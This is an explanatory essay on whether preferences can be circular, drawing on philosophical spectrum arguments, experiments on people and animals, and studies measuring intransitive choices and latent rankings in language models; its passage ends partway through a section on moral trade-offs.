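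Handfield attacks the other half of Temkin's argument, the step from comparative value to circular rankings. If the value of A depends on the available alternatives, then "A is better than B" holds relative to a particular menu. Temkin's examples use three menus, each with two options. When all three options are on one menu, the ranking may be transitive. Temkin objects that people could then no longer carry a judgement from one menu to the next, but Handfield thinks they can do without this. He thinks it matters more that every menu has at least one option that is no worse than any other. He seems to be right about choosing from a menu. But decision theory assumes a single scale for all menus, not one that has to be redrawn for each, so his defence of transitivity does little to support a fixed utility function.

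### Regret

Regret theory, an economic theory of choice under risk, gives comparative value a precise form. A person who takes one gamble and gives up another imagines each way that events could turn out, and compares what they would get with what they would have got. They prefer A to B when

Σ pᵢ Q(u(aᵢ) − u(bᵢ)) > 0.

Here pᵢ is the probability of event i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are what A and B would pay if it happened. The function Q turns a difference in utility into relief if the difference is positive and regret if it is negative. Relief and regret are symmetric, so Q(−x) = −Q(x). Large differences count disproportionately, so Q(2x) is more than twice Q(x) when x is positive. If Q(x) were equal to x, the theory would reduce to expected utility.

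Consider three gambles on the colour of a ball, with each colour equally likely:

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Gamble B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Gamble C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Suppose every $10 is worth one unit of utility and Q squares positive differences. Compared with B, gamble A is one unit behind on red, one unit behind on white and two units ahead on blue. The sum is (−1 − 1 + 4)/3, which is positive, so the person prefers A to B. By the same calculation, the person prefers B to C and C to A. Yet all three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes, so anyone who maximises expected utility is indifferent among them. Majority rule would reverse the circle, since B pays more than A on two of the three colours.

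In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden accept that regret theory allows circular choices. They generalise the theory to choices among more than two gambles and show that, under the general version, a person does not go round the circle forever.

One way to remove the circle is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning $20 after turning down $30 feels worse than winning $20 after turning down $10. If these are different outcomes, the person never faces the same three gambles twice, and no preference is circular. Handfield reports that Alex Voorhoeve has proposed a similar treatment of Temkin's cases. Redescription is reasonable for regret, because the feeling is real and the person may care about avoiding it. But it can remove any circle, so without some limit on its use, transitivity would not rule out any pattern of preferences.

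### Many small steps

The remaining route needs a long chain of options. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his skin. The device has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same. Each week he can try out various settings, and then he may move up by one and receive $10,000. He can never move back down. Each step appears to earn him money without adding pain, but after 1,000 steps he has $10 million and a pain that he would pay any amount to stop. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers the first to the last.

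The additive reply is strongest in this case. If ending the pain is worth more than $10 million to him, the thousand steps together do him more than $10 million worth of harm, so at least one step does more harm than the $10,000 it pays can make up for. He may not be able to tell which step that is, but two settings can feel the same to him and may still differ in how much they hurt. Someone could object that pain is whatever the sufferer notices, so settings that feel the same hurt the same. On that view, 0 hurts as much as 1, 1 as much as 2, and so on up to 1,000, even though 1,000 hurts more than 0, so "hurts as much as" isn't transitive. Quinn concluded that the theory of rational choice itself needs revision.

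In spectrum arguments, the person can notice every step. In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson quotes one by the philosopher Stuart Rachels. Outcome A is a year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly milder pain, C is 10,000 years of slightly milder pain than B, and so on to Z, which is 10^50 years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, because the pain lasts a hundred times longer and hurts only a little less. But according to Rachels, Z is better than A.

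Temkin has put a version of this to thousands of people in his audiences. He first asks whether they would rather have some pain for a while, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. He then asks them to compare two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, and the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. By his estimate, over 95% choose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second. These answers conflict with transitivity, because a long enough series of choices like the first would lead people to prefer the torture to the extra bite if their preferences were transitive. But these are informal shows of hands, and the first question doesn't specify how bad the pains are. People who prefer the shorter pain in general might still reject it at some step if they had to go through the whole series.

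Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the series might never reach mild pain, much as Achilles never catches the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. If the intensity starts at 100 and falls by 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, it always stays above 80. Carlson answers that the argument only needs steps of equal size. If a drop of one point is always small enough to be outweighed by a longer duration, 99 steps lead from 100 to 1. He adds that people can distinguish only finitely many levels of pain. This rebuts the charge that the argument is invalid, but Carlson leaves open whether its premises are true.

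Circular preferences don't require small steps. Muñoz uses a spectrum of 100 populations, from population 1, with 10^11 people whose lives have a quality of 100, to population 100, with 10^110 people whose lives have a quality of 1. Each population has ten times as many people as the one before, and their lives are one point worse. He ranks them with a threshold rule. If average quality differs by 99 points or more, the population with the higher average ranks higher. Otherwise, the one with the higher total does. Population 100 then beats population 99, and so on down to population 1, which beats population 100. But populations 100, 50 and 1 also form a circle by themselves, so the circle doesn't depend on imperceptible differences or vague boundaries. Muñoz calls the rule simplistic but much more plausible than majority rule. It also has odd results, since it ranks population 99, whose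 lives have a quality of only 2, above population 1.

Temkin once concluded from such cases that "better than" is not transitive. He now draws the weaker conclusion that three attractive claims can't all be true: "better than" is transitive, a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts much longer, and no amount of very mild pain is as bad as a long period of torture. He thinks he has to give up one of them but can't bear to lose any. Total utilitarians reject the claim about torture. On their view, if torture is a million times as intense as the discomfort of a mosquito bite, two million years of that discomfort are as bad as two years of torture, and a longer period of discomfort is worse. Most people find this hard to accept, but it is unclear how far anyone can trust their reaction to such durations, and Rachels's 10^50 years are vastly longer than the age of the universe. Temkin replies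 that similar arguments work with many people suffering at the same time.

Others blame the intuitions. Nebel (2018) treats spectrum arguments as a form of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Horta's *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (2014) likewise concludes that people's intuitions about these cases are inconsistent, which he says makes it harder to believe that intuitions track moral facts independent of anyone's preferences.

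### Whether "better than" is transitive by definition

According to the philosopher John Broome, no example could show that betterness runs in a circle, because "better than" is transitive by its meaning. The usual comparison is with "taller than". Someone who says that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Cy and Cy is taller than Ann has misused the word "taller" rather than discovered a strange fact about height.

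Temkin grants that people may use "better than" in this way, but he thinks another sense matters more. In that sense, A is better than B if there is most reason, from an impartial point of view, to rank A above B given everything relevant to comparing them. A definition can't settle whether that relation is transitive, because the answer depends on what the reasons are like. Handfield's "more ertnog than" also shows that a phrase can have the grammar of a comparative without being transitive, although Broome's supporters could reply that a philosopher invented the phrase and that ordinary language has no such comparatives.

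Nebel defends transitivity without relying on the definition. If an outcome is good, anything better than it must surely be good too. So if any outcome in a circle is good, all of them are. In Temkin's spectrum, if the pleasant life with sixteen mosquito bites a month is good, the life with two years of torture must be good too. Nebel concludes that anyone who accepts such circles has to give up either transitivity or the concepts of good and bad, and that it is better to reject the circles. Giving up the concepts of good and bad seems more serious than misusing the word "better", because people also judge things good or bad without comparing them to anything.

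Neither argument makes circular preferences impossible. If Broome is right, the reader who prefers Dina to Ellie, Ellie to Fumi and Fumi to Dina can't truthfully say that each is better than the next, but still has those preferences. Baumann (2022) goes further, arguing in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

People rely on transitivity more often than they notice. In Temkin's example, a buyer choosing among seven cars test-drives two, discards the worse one, compares the better one with the next car, and so on, reaching a decision after six comparisons. This method works if the buyer's preferences are transitive. But if the buyer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and all three to the other four, the winner is whichever of the three the buyer tests last.

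## Whether people and animals choose in circles

The rules described so far show how someone could choose in a circle, but experiments are needed to find out whether anyone does. Because choices are noisy, a single circle is weak evidence, so experimenters offer the same pairs many times and record how often each option is chosen. Much of the dispute since the 1950s has been about which frequencies would count as circular.

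### Separating circles from noise

The most common test is weak stochastic transitivity. To pass, someone who picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time must also pick A over C at least half the time. For example, someone who takes an apple over a banana 60% of the time and a banana over chocolate 70% of the time must take an apple over chocolate at least 50% of the time.

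Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least as high as the higher of the other two, which here means at least 70%. Anyone whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model passes, because the differences between scores add up. But failing is weak evidence of circular preferences, since someone with a fixed ranking could fail just because the apple and the chocolate are hard to compare.

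Even weak stochastic transitivity can fail without any circular preference. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a professor who lets a student choose two possible meeting places and then picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. From Monday's classroom, the alumni centre (A) is nearest, then the library (B), then the coffee shop (C). On Wednesdays the order is B, C, A, and on Fridays it is C, A, B. Over many weeks, she picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. This is Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters.

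Regenwetter and his co-authors prefer to test whether any mixture of rankings could have produced the frequencies. For three options, the frequencies must satisfy the triangle inequality,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

and the five similar inequalities that come from relabelling the options. If the person always has to pick one option, this amounts to saying that P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over A) add up to at most 2. Any ranking agrees with at most two of those three choices, so no mixture of rankings can average more than two. The professor's total is exactly 2, so she passes.

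A colleague of hers picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings fits them, because his rates of picking A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and a mixture of rankings allows at most 2. With five options there are 20 distinct triangle inequalities of this kind, and a mixture of strict rankings fits if and only if all of them hold.

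Neither result of this test is conclusive. The colleague might always rank A above B above C, but slip 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% of the time on the third. Someone who goes round the circle one way on half the trials and the other way on the rest would pick each option in a pair half the time. Their total would be only 1.5, although their preferences are never transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of circular preferences might also fit their data, but favour rankings as the simpler explanation.

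### Marriage partners

May asked 62 college students in 1954 to compare three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. X beat Y by 39 to 23, Y beat Z by 57 to 5, and Z beat X by 33 to 29.

The majority's circle could have come from students with different rankings, but 17 students chose in a circle themselves. All 17 preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as they would if they had picked whoever was better on two of the three attributes from each pair.

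Each student saw each pair only once, so some of the 17 may have wavered. Wavering can produce circles even when they all run in the same direction, as these did. The students split almost evenly between X and Z, so that was probably the hardest comparison, and the most common ranking was X, Y, Z. A student with that ranking who wavered and chose Z over X would produce the circle that May found.

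### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, wrote that no earlier study of preferences, including May's, had conclusively shown a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. He set out to produce one with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
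| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to follow a threshold rule that can produce a circle. They would ignore the small difference in shading between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but notice the larger difference between a and e and take the better chance.

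Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each saw every pair 20 times, mixed with other gambles so that they would not remember earlier answers. The first participant took a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but took a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by Tversky's statistical test five of the violations were too large to be chance.

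In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky kept 15 of them and gave each a set of five applicants, spaced to suit the threshold the student seemed to use. About 31% of the triples were circular. His threshold model predicted 30%, and the best-fitting model without circular preferences predicted 20%.

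None of the 15 had noticed that their choices were circular, and a few denied it. One said he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the threshold rule to him, he replied, "It is a reasonable way to make choices."

### Regret experiments

The economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested for a circle that regret theory predicts, in experiments published in 1989 and 1991. In the basic design, people choose among a safer bet with a good chance of a modest prize, a riskier bet with a small chance of a large prize, and a guaranteed sum of money. The theory allows someone to prefer the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier bet to the guaranteed sum, and the guaranteed sum to the safer bet. Circles in this direction were much more common than circles in the opposite direction, and the experimenters took the imbalance as evidence that the circles were not random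 errors.

But errors can also produce more circles in one direction than in the other. Suppose everyone behaves like the professor's colleague, with a fixed ranking and slips on 10%, 10% and 30% of trials for the three pairs. If each person chooses once from each pair, about 24% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3) will choose in a circle in one direction and 0.7% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7) in the other. The first direction would be about 35 times as common, although nobody has a circular preference.

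Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and found that transitive preferences with errors could explain the choices. However, they had to assume error rates that in some cases exceeded 25%, which is high for choices between two simple bets. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) concluded that there was still no consensus that any situation systematically produces violations of transitivity.

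### The case that preferences are transitive

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution, and their corrected test left only one of his eight participants with a significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle inequalities to the same eight people. Six violated them, but only one clearly. For example, Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, for a total of 2.15, when the limit is 2. With 20 trials per pair, the standard error of that total is about 0.17, so the excess could easily be due to chance.

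They also object that Tversky picked participants who already seemed prone to circles. This selection matters a great deal when estimating how common circles are. If the ten students he sent home would all have passed, one failure among 18 people is about what a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. Tversky replied that choosing people by a separate test has no bearing on whether a given person is circular. That seems right as a defence of his own claim, since he never said that most people are circular.

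Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 further data sets, including May's and those of Loomes and his co-authors. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is fewer than chance alone should produce. But these data pool many people's choices, which can hide a large minority who choose in a circle. In May's experiment, 27% of the students did so, yet the group's total was only 2.08. The total is the average, across students, of how many of the circle's three steps their choices matched. The 17 students who chose in a circle matched all three, but 12 others matched only one, and the rest matched two.

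Their own experiment avoided the pooling. They recruited 18 students without screening them and gave each three sets of five gambles, with 20 trials per pair. One set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, another had equal average payouts, and the third offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequalities, on both cash sets. Two failures in 54 tests is again fewer than would be expected from false alarms alone.

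In simulations, the test correctly rejected about 77% of randomly chosen patterns that no mixture of rankings fits. But random patterns are probably further outside the limits than most real people's choices would be. Tversky's first participant looks strikingly circular and still passes, so passing is only weak evidence against circular preferences.

### Replies to the mixture test

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared transitive models with specific models of how circular preferences might arise. They used data on 116 people from Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it, including the one by Regenwetter's group. In their main model, people weigh the difference in probability against the difference in prize, but the weights are not proportional to the differences. For 41 people, the best-supported model violated weak stochastic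 transitivity, and for 26 of those 41 it also violated a triangle inequality. The 116 include 26 people whom the original experimenters had screened out and never fully tested.

They also used one set of each person's choices to predict another. Of the 29 people they expected to violate weak stochastic transitivity, 20 did so in the other set. Of the 31 they did not expect to violate it, 5 did. This is good evidence that the pattern is a stable trait, and it makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence against a mixture of rankings, because a mixture can also be stable, as with the professor, who would produce the same apparent circle every term.

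Tversky's threshold rule did worse than the smoother model for most of the people whose choices seemed circular. These people appear to have considered every difference, even small ones.

The way options are displayed also affects whether people choose in circles. *Intransitivity of Preferences* had suggested that people are more likely to compare options attribute by attribute when the display encourages it. In three experiments, *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) found violations of transitivity by the standard that Regenwetter's group had recommended, but far fewer when the display made it easy to judge each option as a whole. If the same person chooses in a circle with one layout but not with another, it is harder to say that the circle reflects what they value.

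### Evidence from response times

Many different preferences can produce the same choice frequencies, so *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) added data on how long people took to choose. People tend to choose faster and make fewer errors when they strongly prefer one option, so choices that go against a person's preference should tend to be slow.

Under their method, a person counts as preferring A to B if, within every time limit, they picked A at least as often as B. One participant usually took a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, the 38% chance over a 35% chance of $450, and the 35% chance over the 41% chance. The response times supported all three preferences, so the circle counts as real. Another participant's choice frequencies were also circular, but the response times did not confirm one of the three preferences, so that case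 remains unresolved.

They applied the method to data from two existing experiments. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices between gambles, and in the other, 30 people each made 200 choices inside a brain scanner. In the first experiment, the method could determine every preference in 21% of the possible loops, and on average 19% of those loops were circular. In the second, it could do so for 54% of the possible loops, and on average 14% of those were circular.

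Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these circles, whatever form the noise takes. This is the best evidence so far that some people's preferences are circular, but it assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If the professor took equally long over every choice, the method would count her preferences as circular, although she follows a ranking every day. It would avoid this error only if she chose faster when one place was much nearer than the other. That seems reasonable to expect of most people, but it is an extra assumption, and choice frequencies alone can't test it.

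### Sacred values

The anthropologist Scott Atran studied choices closer to the conflicts of value that interested McCulloch than gambles that differ by a few cents. He interviewed Islamist militants in Indonesia, all of whom regarded both jihad and the pilgrimage to Mecca as sacred. As Philosophy Talk retells his 2010 book *Talking to the Enemy*, they generally preferred an attack that the attacker survives to an equally effective suicide attack. They tended to prefer the pilgrimage to the attack they would survive, but they preferred the suicide attack to the pilgrimage. Atran concluded that sacred values aren't transitive.

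The words "generally" and "tended" leave it unclear whether any one militant gave all three answers. If different militants made up each majority, the circular pattern could be another case of Condorcet's paradox.

Even if each militant did give all three answers, the options may have meant different things in different pairs. Philosophy Talk draws a comparison with a guest who takes three pieces of cake over two, and two over one, but takes one when the choice is between one and three. The guest may not want to look greedy. Similarly, a militant might look afraid to die if he picks the pilgrimage over a suicide attack, but not if he picks it over an attack he would survive. This is only a guess, but Atran's result doesn't rule it out, and doing so would take questions designed to test it.

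### Animals

Experiments on animals avoid worries about politeness and reputation, but they have the same statistical problems. Sharoni Shafir reported in 1994 that some honeybees chose in a circle among artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. Thomas Waite reported in 2001 that grey jays also did so when choosing between a few raisins near the entrance of a tube and more raisins further in. A jay would give up a raisin to avoid going a little deeper, but not two raisins to avoid going much deeper.

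Regenwetter and colleagues object that both studies looked for one particular circle and tested the pairs separately, which makes false alarms more likely. But when they tested all of Waite's pairs together, four of his 12 jays still violated the triangle inequalities significantly. Four or more failures would happen by chance in only about two of every thousand such experiments, given a 5% false-alarm rate for each jay. This is some of the best evidence for circular choice, although their paper argues that there is little of it. The calculation assumes that a jay's trials are independent, which may be wrong because a bird that has just hidden several raisins may be in a different state from one that hasn't.

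Fruit flies' preferences seem to be transitive. Devin Arbuthnott and colleagues reported in 2017 that when male flies chose between females from different genetic lines, their choices were consistent with a single ranking.

Shachar Iwanir and colleagues found the opposite in a 2019 study of nematodes, which they let move towards different attractive smells. The worms' choices violated transitivity, and the researchers traced this to particular sensory neurons in which one smell altered the response to another. The finding resembles McCulloch's idea more closely than anything he could cite, because it links circular choice to a lopsided interaction in a very small nervous system. Such experiments usually count how many worms reach each smell, so they describe groups rather than individuals, as with McCulloch's hundred rats. This is less of a problem for laboratory worms because they are nearly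 identical genetically, but their states can still differ.

According to Lab Manager's *Mathematical Models and Statistical Techniques for Testing Rationality*, Regenwetter and four co-authors found in a later guide that most claims about animal rationality, whether for or against it, lacked sufficient support.

### When natural selection favours circular choice

An animal that chooses in a circle may be doing what is best for it. The biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston modelled this in 2014. As *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* summarises the result, the options in front of an animal carry information, so the best choice can change with what else is present. In particular, food available now may still be available soon.

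A simplified case shows how this can produce a circle. Suppose an animal finds two foods at a time and wants as much energy as possible. Each food disappears after a fixed time unless the animal has started eating it.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 3 |

When the animal finds A and B, it should eat A first. That takes four minutes, and B is still there afterwards, so it can eat both and get 2 units in total. If it started with B, A would be gone by the time it finished. When it finds B and C, it should eat B first, which takes two minutes, and then C, for a total of 3 units. If it started with C, B would be gone. When it finds A and C, it can eat only one before the other disappears, so it should take C, which has more energy. The animal therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

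Yet the animal is maximising a single number throughout. Its scale ranks whole meals, such as "A and then B", and the circle appears only when an observer records just the first bite. Veit's *What to make of intransitive preferences?* cites biology as a field in which researchers have shown that violations of transitivity occur and can be rational. The model supports the claim that they can be rational. A circle in an animal's choices is therefore not enough to show that the animal has no scale of value, because the observer may have misidentified its options.

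### McCulloch's premise

McCulloch wrote in 1945 as if experiments had already established circular preference under constant conditions, but according to Tversky, nobody had conclusively shown it by 1969. The evidence is much better now, and a minority of people probably do have circular preferences among gambles that experimenters designed to elicit them. This may be enough for McCulloch's argument, since he needed only one instance to deny that all values lie on one scale.

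Tversky's finding is smaller than the one McCulloch had in mind. Tversky's subjects chose in a circle among five versions of the same bet, and the average payoffs of the best and worst versions differ by only 37 cents. McCulloch's rats were supposed to choose in a circle among food, sex and avoiding pain. Atran's evidence is the closest we have for people choosing among goods this different, but it is also the weakest.

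His requirement that conditions stay constant is also hard to meet in a good experiment, because ruling out slips takes many rounds of choices and conditions change in the meantime. Tversky's participants, for example, chose over five weeks. Measuring response times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so the claim that anyone's preferences are circular at a single moment still depends partly on a theory of how people choose.

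## Whether language models choose in circles

The constant conditions that McCulloch required are much easier to arrange for language models than for people or animals. An experimenter can start a new conversation for every question, so that each choice begins from the same state, and can repeat a question thousands of times. But small changes in a question's layout can change a model's answer, and researchers disagree about how to handle this. Partly for that reason, some report that capable models hardly ever choose in circles, while others find circles in almost every model they test. In these experiments, a model "prefers" an option if it tends to choose that option, whether or not it has feelings about it.

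### Fewer circles in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama, to choose between two events at a time by answering "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times.

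The researchers sampled three events at random and measured how likely a model's choices among them were to form a circle. This probability fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest, compared with 25% for random choices. The researchers also fitted a random utility model, which gives each event an average score and its own amount of random variation. It predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They concluded that the larger models have coherent value systems.

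The rate of circles can fall without any change in a model's ranking. Take three options with Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. Three independent choices, one for each pair, form a circle in either direction about 13% of the time. If the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, the ranking stays the same but the rate drops to about 3%. Larger models chose more decisively, so at least some of the decline probably comes from less noise.

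The choice of events also matters. Most comparisons between a kayak, $10 and an asteroid impact are easy, whereas Tversky needed five nearly equal gambles to get people to choose in circles. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models compared different answers to the same question, which are presumably harder to tell apart. GPT-4o chose in a circle in 4.7% of the triples that allowed a test, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%.

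Close comparisons don't always produce circles, though. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described only by their expected return and standard deviation. The models' choices were transitive or very nearly so. With only two numbers per option, a model may be able to apply the same trade-off every time.

### Position bias

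Many models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of what the options are. This can look like a circular preference. A model that always picks the first option will choose in a circle if it sees the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A, but will appear to have a consistent ranking if the last pair is A–C instead. If an experimenter asks about each of the three pairs once, with the two options in random order, such a model will choose in a circle a quarter of the time.

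Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always says "A" comes out at 50–50. They interpret this as indifference, citing their finding that averaging made the fitted scores much better at predicting held-out choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) instead counts an answer that depends on the order as a failure of completeness.

The evidence supports averaging, but it doesn't show that the models are indifferent. A model could slightly favour the kayak but have a stronger bias towards whichever option comes first. It would then always pick the first option despite preferring the kayak, and averaging would still improve the predictions.

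### Choices that the model has to carry out

The events in *Utility Engineering* were hypothetical, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models do what they chose. They tested 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions, mostly real ones from the website Quora, and answered the one it picked. In another, it chose between two tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, and started work on the one it picked.

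More capable models chose in circles less often. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the circle rate was −0.67. The rate also fell with capability on the occupational tasks, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.63 across six measures of capability.

Wang and colleagues randomised the order of each pair but calculated the circle rate from the raw choices, so position bias could raise it. They repeated the analysis without the models that would pick one position at least 76% of the time when the two options were equally good. On the questions, the correlation was −0.60 across the 14 remaining models. On the occupational tasks, it was −0.25 across the 13 remaining models, which could easily be chance.

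They nevertheless prefer the figures for all 20 models, because choices that form a circle are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a model's choices. But a model with a complete ranking and a strong bias towards the first option still has a scale of value, so the results without the biased models are better evidence of whether a scale exists.

### Circles that simple noise does not explain

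If circular choices were only noise around one set of scores, they should follow a predictable pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open-weight models and four tasks. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

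The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the rate of picking A over C to be at least the higher of the rates for A over B and B over C. Chawla and colleagues averaged how far the models fell short of this requirement over all triples, then compared the result with simulated choices that depended only on the gap between two items' overall win rates. The models' average shortfall was larger than the simulations' in nearly every case. This held when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.

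The excess was often small. It was about nine percentage points per triple for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this many choices, even a tiny departure from the simple model is statistically significant.

Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that every item is equally noisy, so it doesn't support their conclusion that no single ranking, however noisy, could produce these choices. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, and their scores vary from choice to choice with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. In the kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 58% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as it beats B, so it fails here even though the average scores give one ranking.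 Chawla and colleagues' results do count against the Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models.

Unequal noise can't explain every case. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No ranking fits all three tendencies.

### Several rankings in one model

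Chawla and colleagues think such circles come from several rankings inside one language model, as in Condorcet's paradox. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, treating some choices as coin flips, and calculated an effective number of rankings. Two equally common rankings count as 2, and a rare ranking adds less than a common one.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
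|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

(An asterisk marks an unreliable fit.)

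The human figure comes from three rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protects doctors and executives, and a third has the remaining 15%. Several rankings are expected because the data pools many people's votes. A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas, and it resembled the most common human one.

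The mixture often predicted unseen pairs better than a single ranking did, especially on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. But half-lives have a correct order, so several rankings of them can only reflect mistakes. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and interpret the several rankings on moral dilemmas as different systems of value. The moral rankings could partly reflect confusion too, since we can't use the fitted model to distinguish confusion from different values.

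The mixture also doesn't explain every circle. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks, yet it failed the test for a single noisy ranking on all four. Something other than a mixture must explain the failures on those three tasks, such as unequal noise or a preference that really is circular.

It is also hard to confirm that a model switches between rankings. Someone could follow Regenwetter's professor on Monday and check whether all of that day's choices fit one ranking. In these experiments, every choice came from a separate conversation, so nobody saw two choices made under the same ranking. The data also combined four prompt wordings, some of which told the model to play a role, such as a professional comedian, so the different rankings may come from different prompts.

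### How one scale can fit well while circles remain

A scale can predict most of a model's choices even if every option belongs to a circle. Suppose a model chooses between 30 options, ranked in ten groups of three. It always prefers anything in a higher group to anything in a lower one, but within each group it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The 30 options make 435 pairs, 405 of them between groups. A scale can correctly order all 405 and two of the three pairs in each group, for a total of 425, or 98%.

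Predicting held-out choices is harder. When an experimenter hides the choice between A and B, a scale that fits the other two choices in the group ranks B above C and C above A, so it wrongly predicts B over A. Even if the scale makes this mistake for all 30 pairs within groups, it predicts 405 of the 435 choices correctly, or 93%.

The circles are also rare, since thirty options form 4,060 triples and only ten of those (0.25%) are circular. So the low rate that Mazeika and colleagues found is compatible with the structured circles in Chawla and colleagues' results. The 500 events in *Utility Engineering* form about 20.7 million triples, and a rate just under 1% would allow some 200,000 circles.

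### Moral trade-offs

Wasson and colleagues asked five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) which of two wrongs was worse. They used seven kinds of wrong, including physical cruelty, unfairness and disloyalty, each illustrated by one-sentence vignettes. The six sets of vignettes ranged from more to less severe. Each model saw every pair in both orders, which makes 60 choice sets of 21 pairs each.

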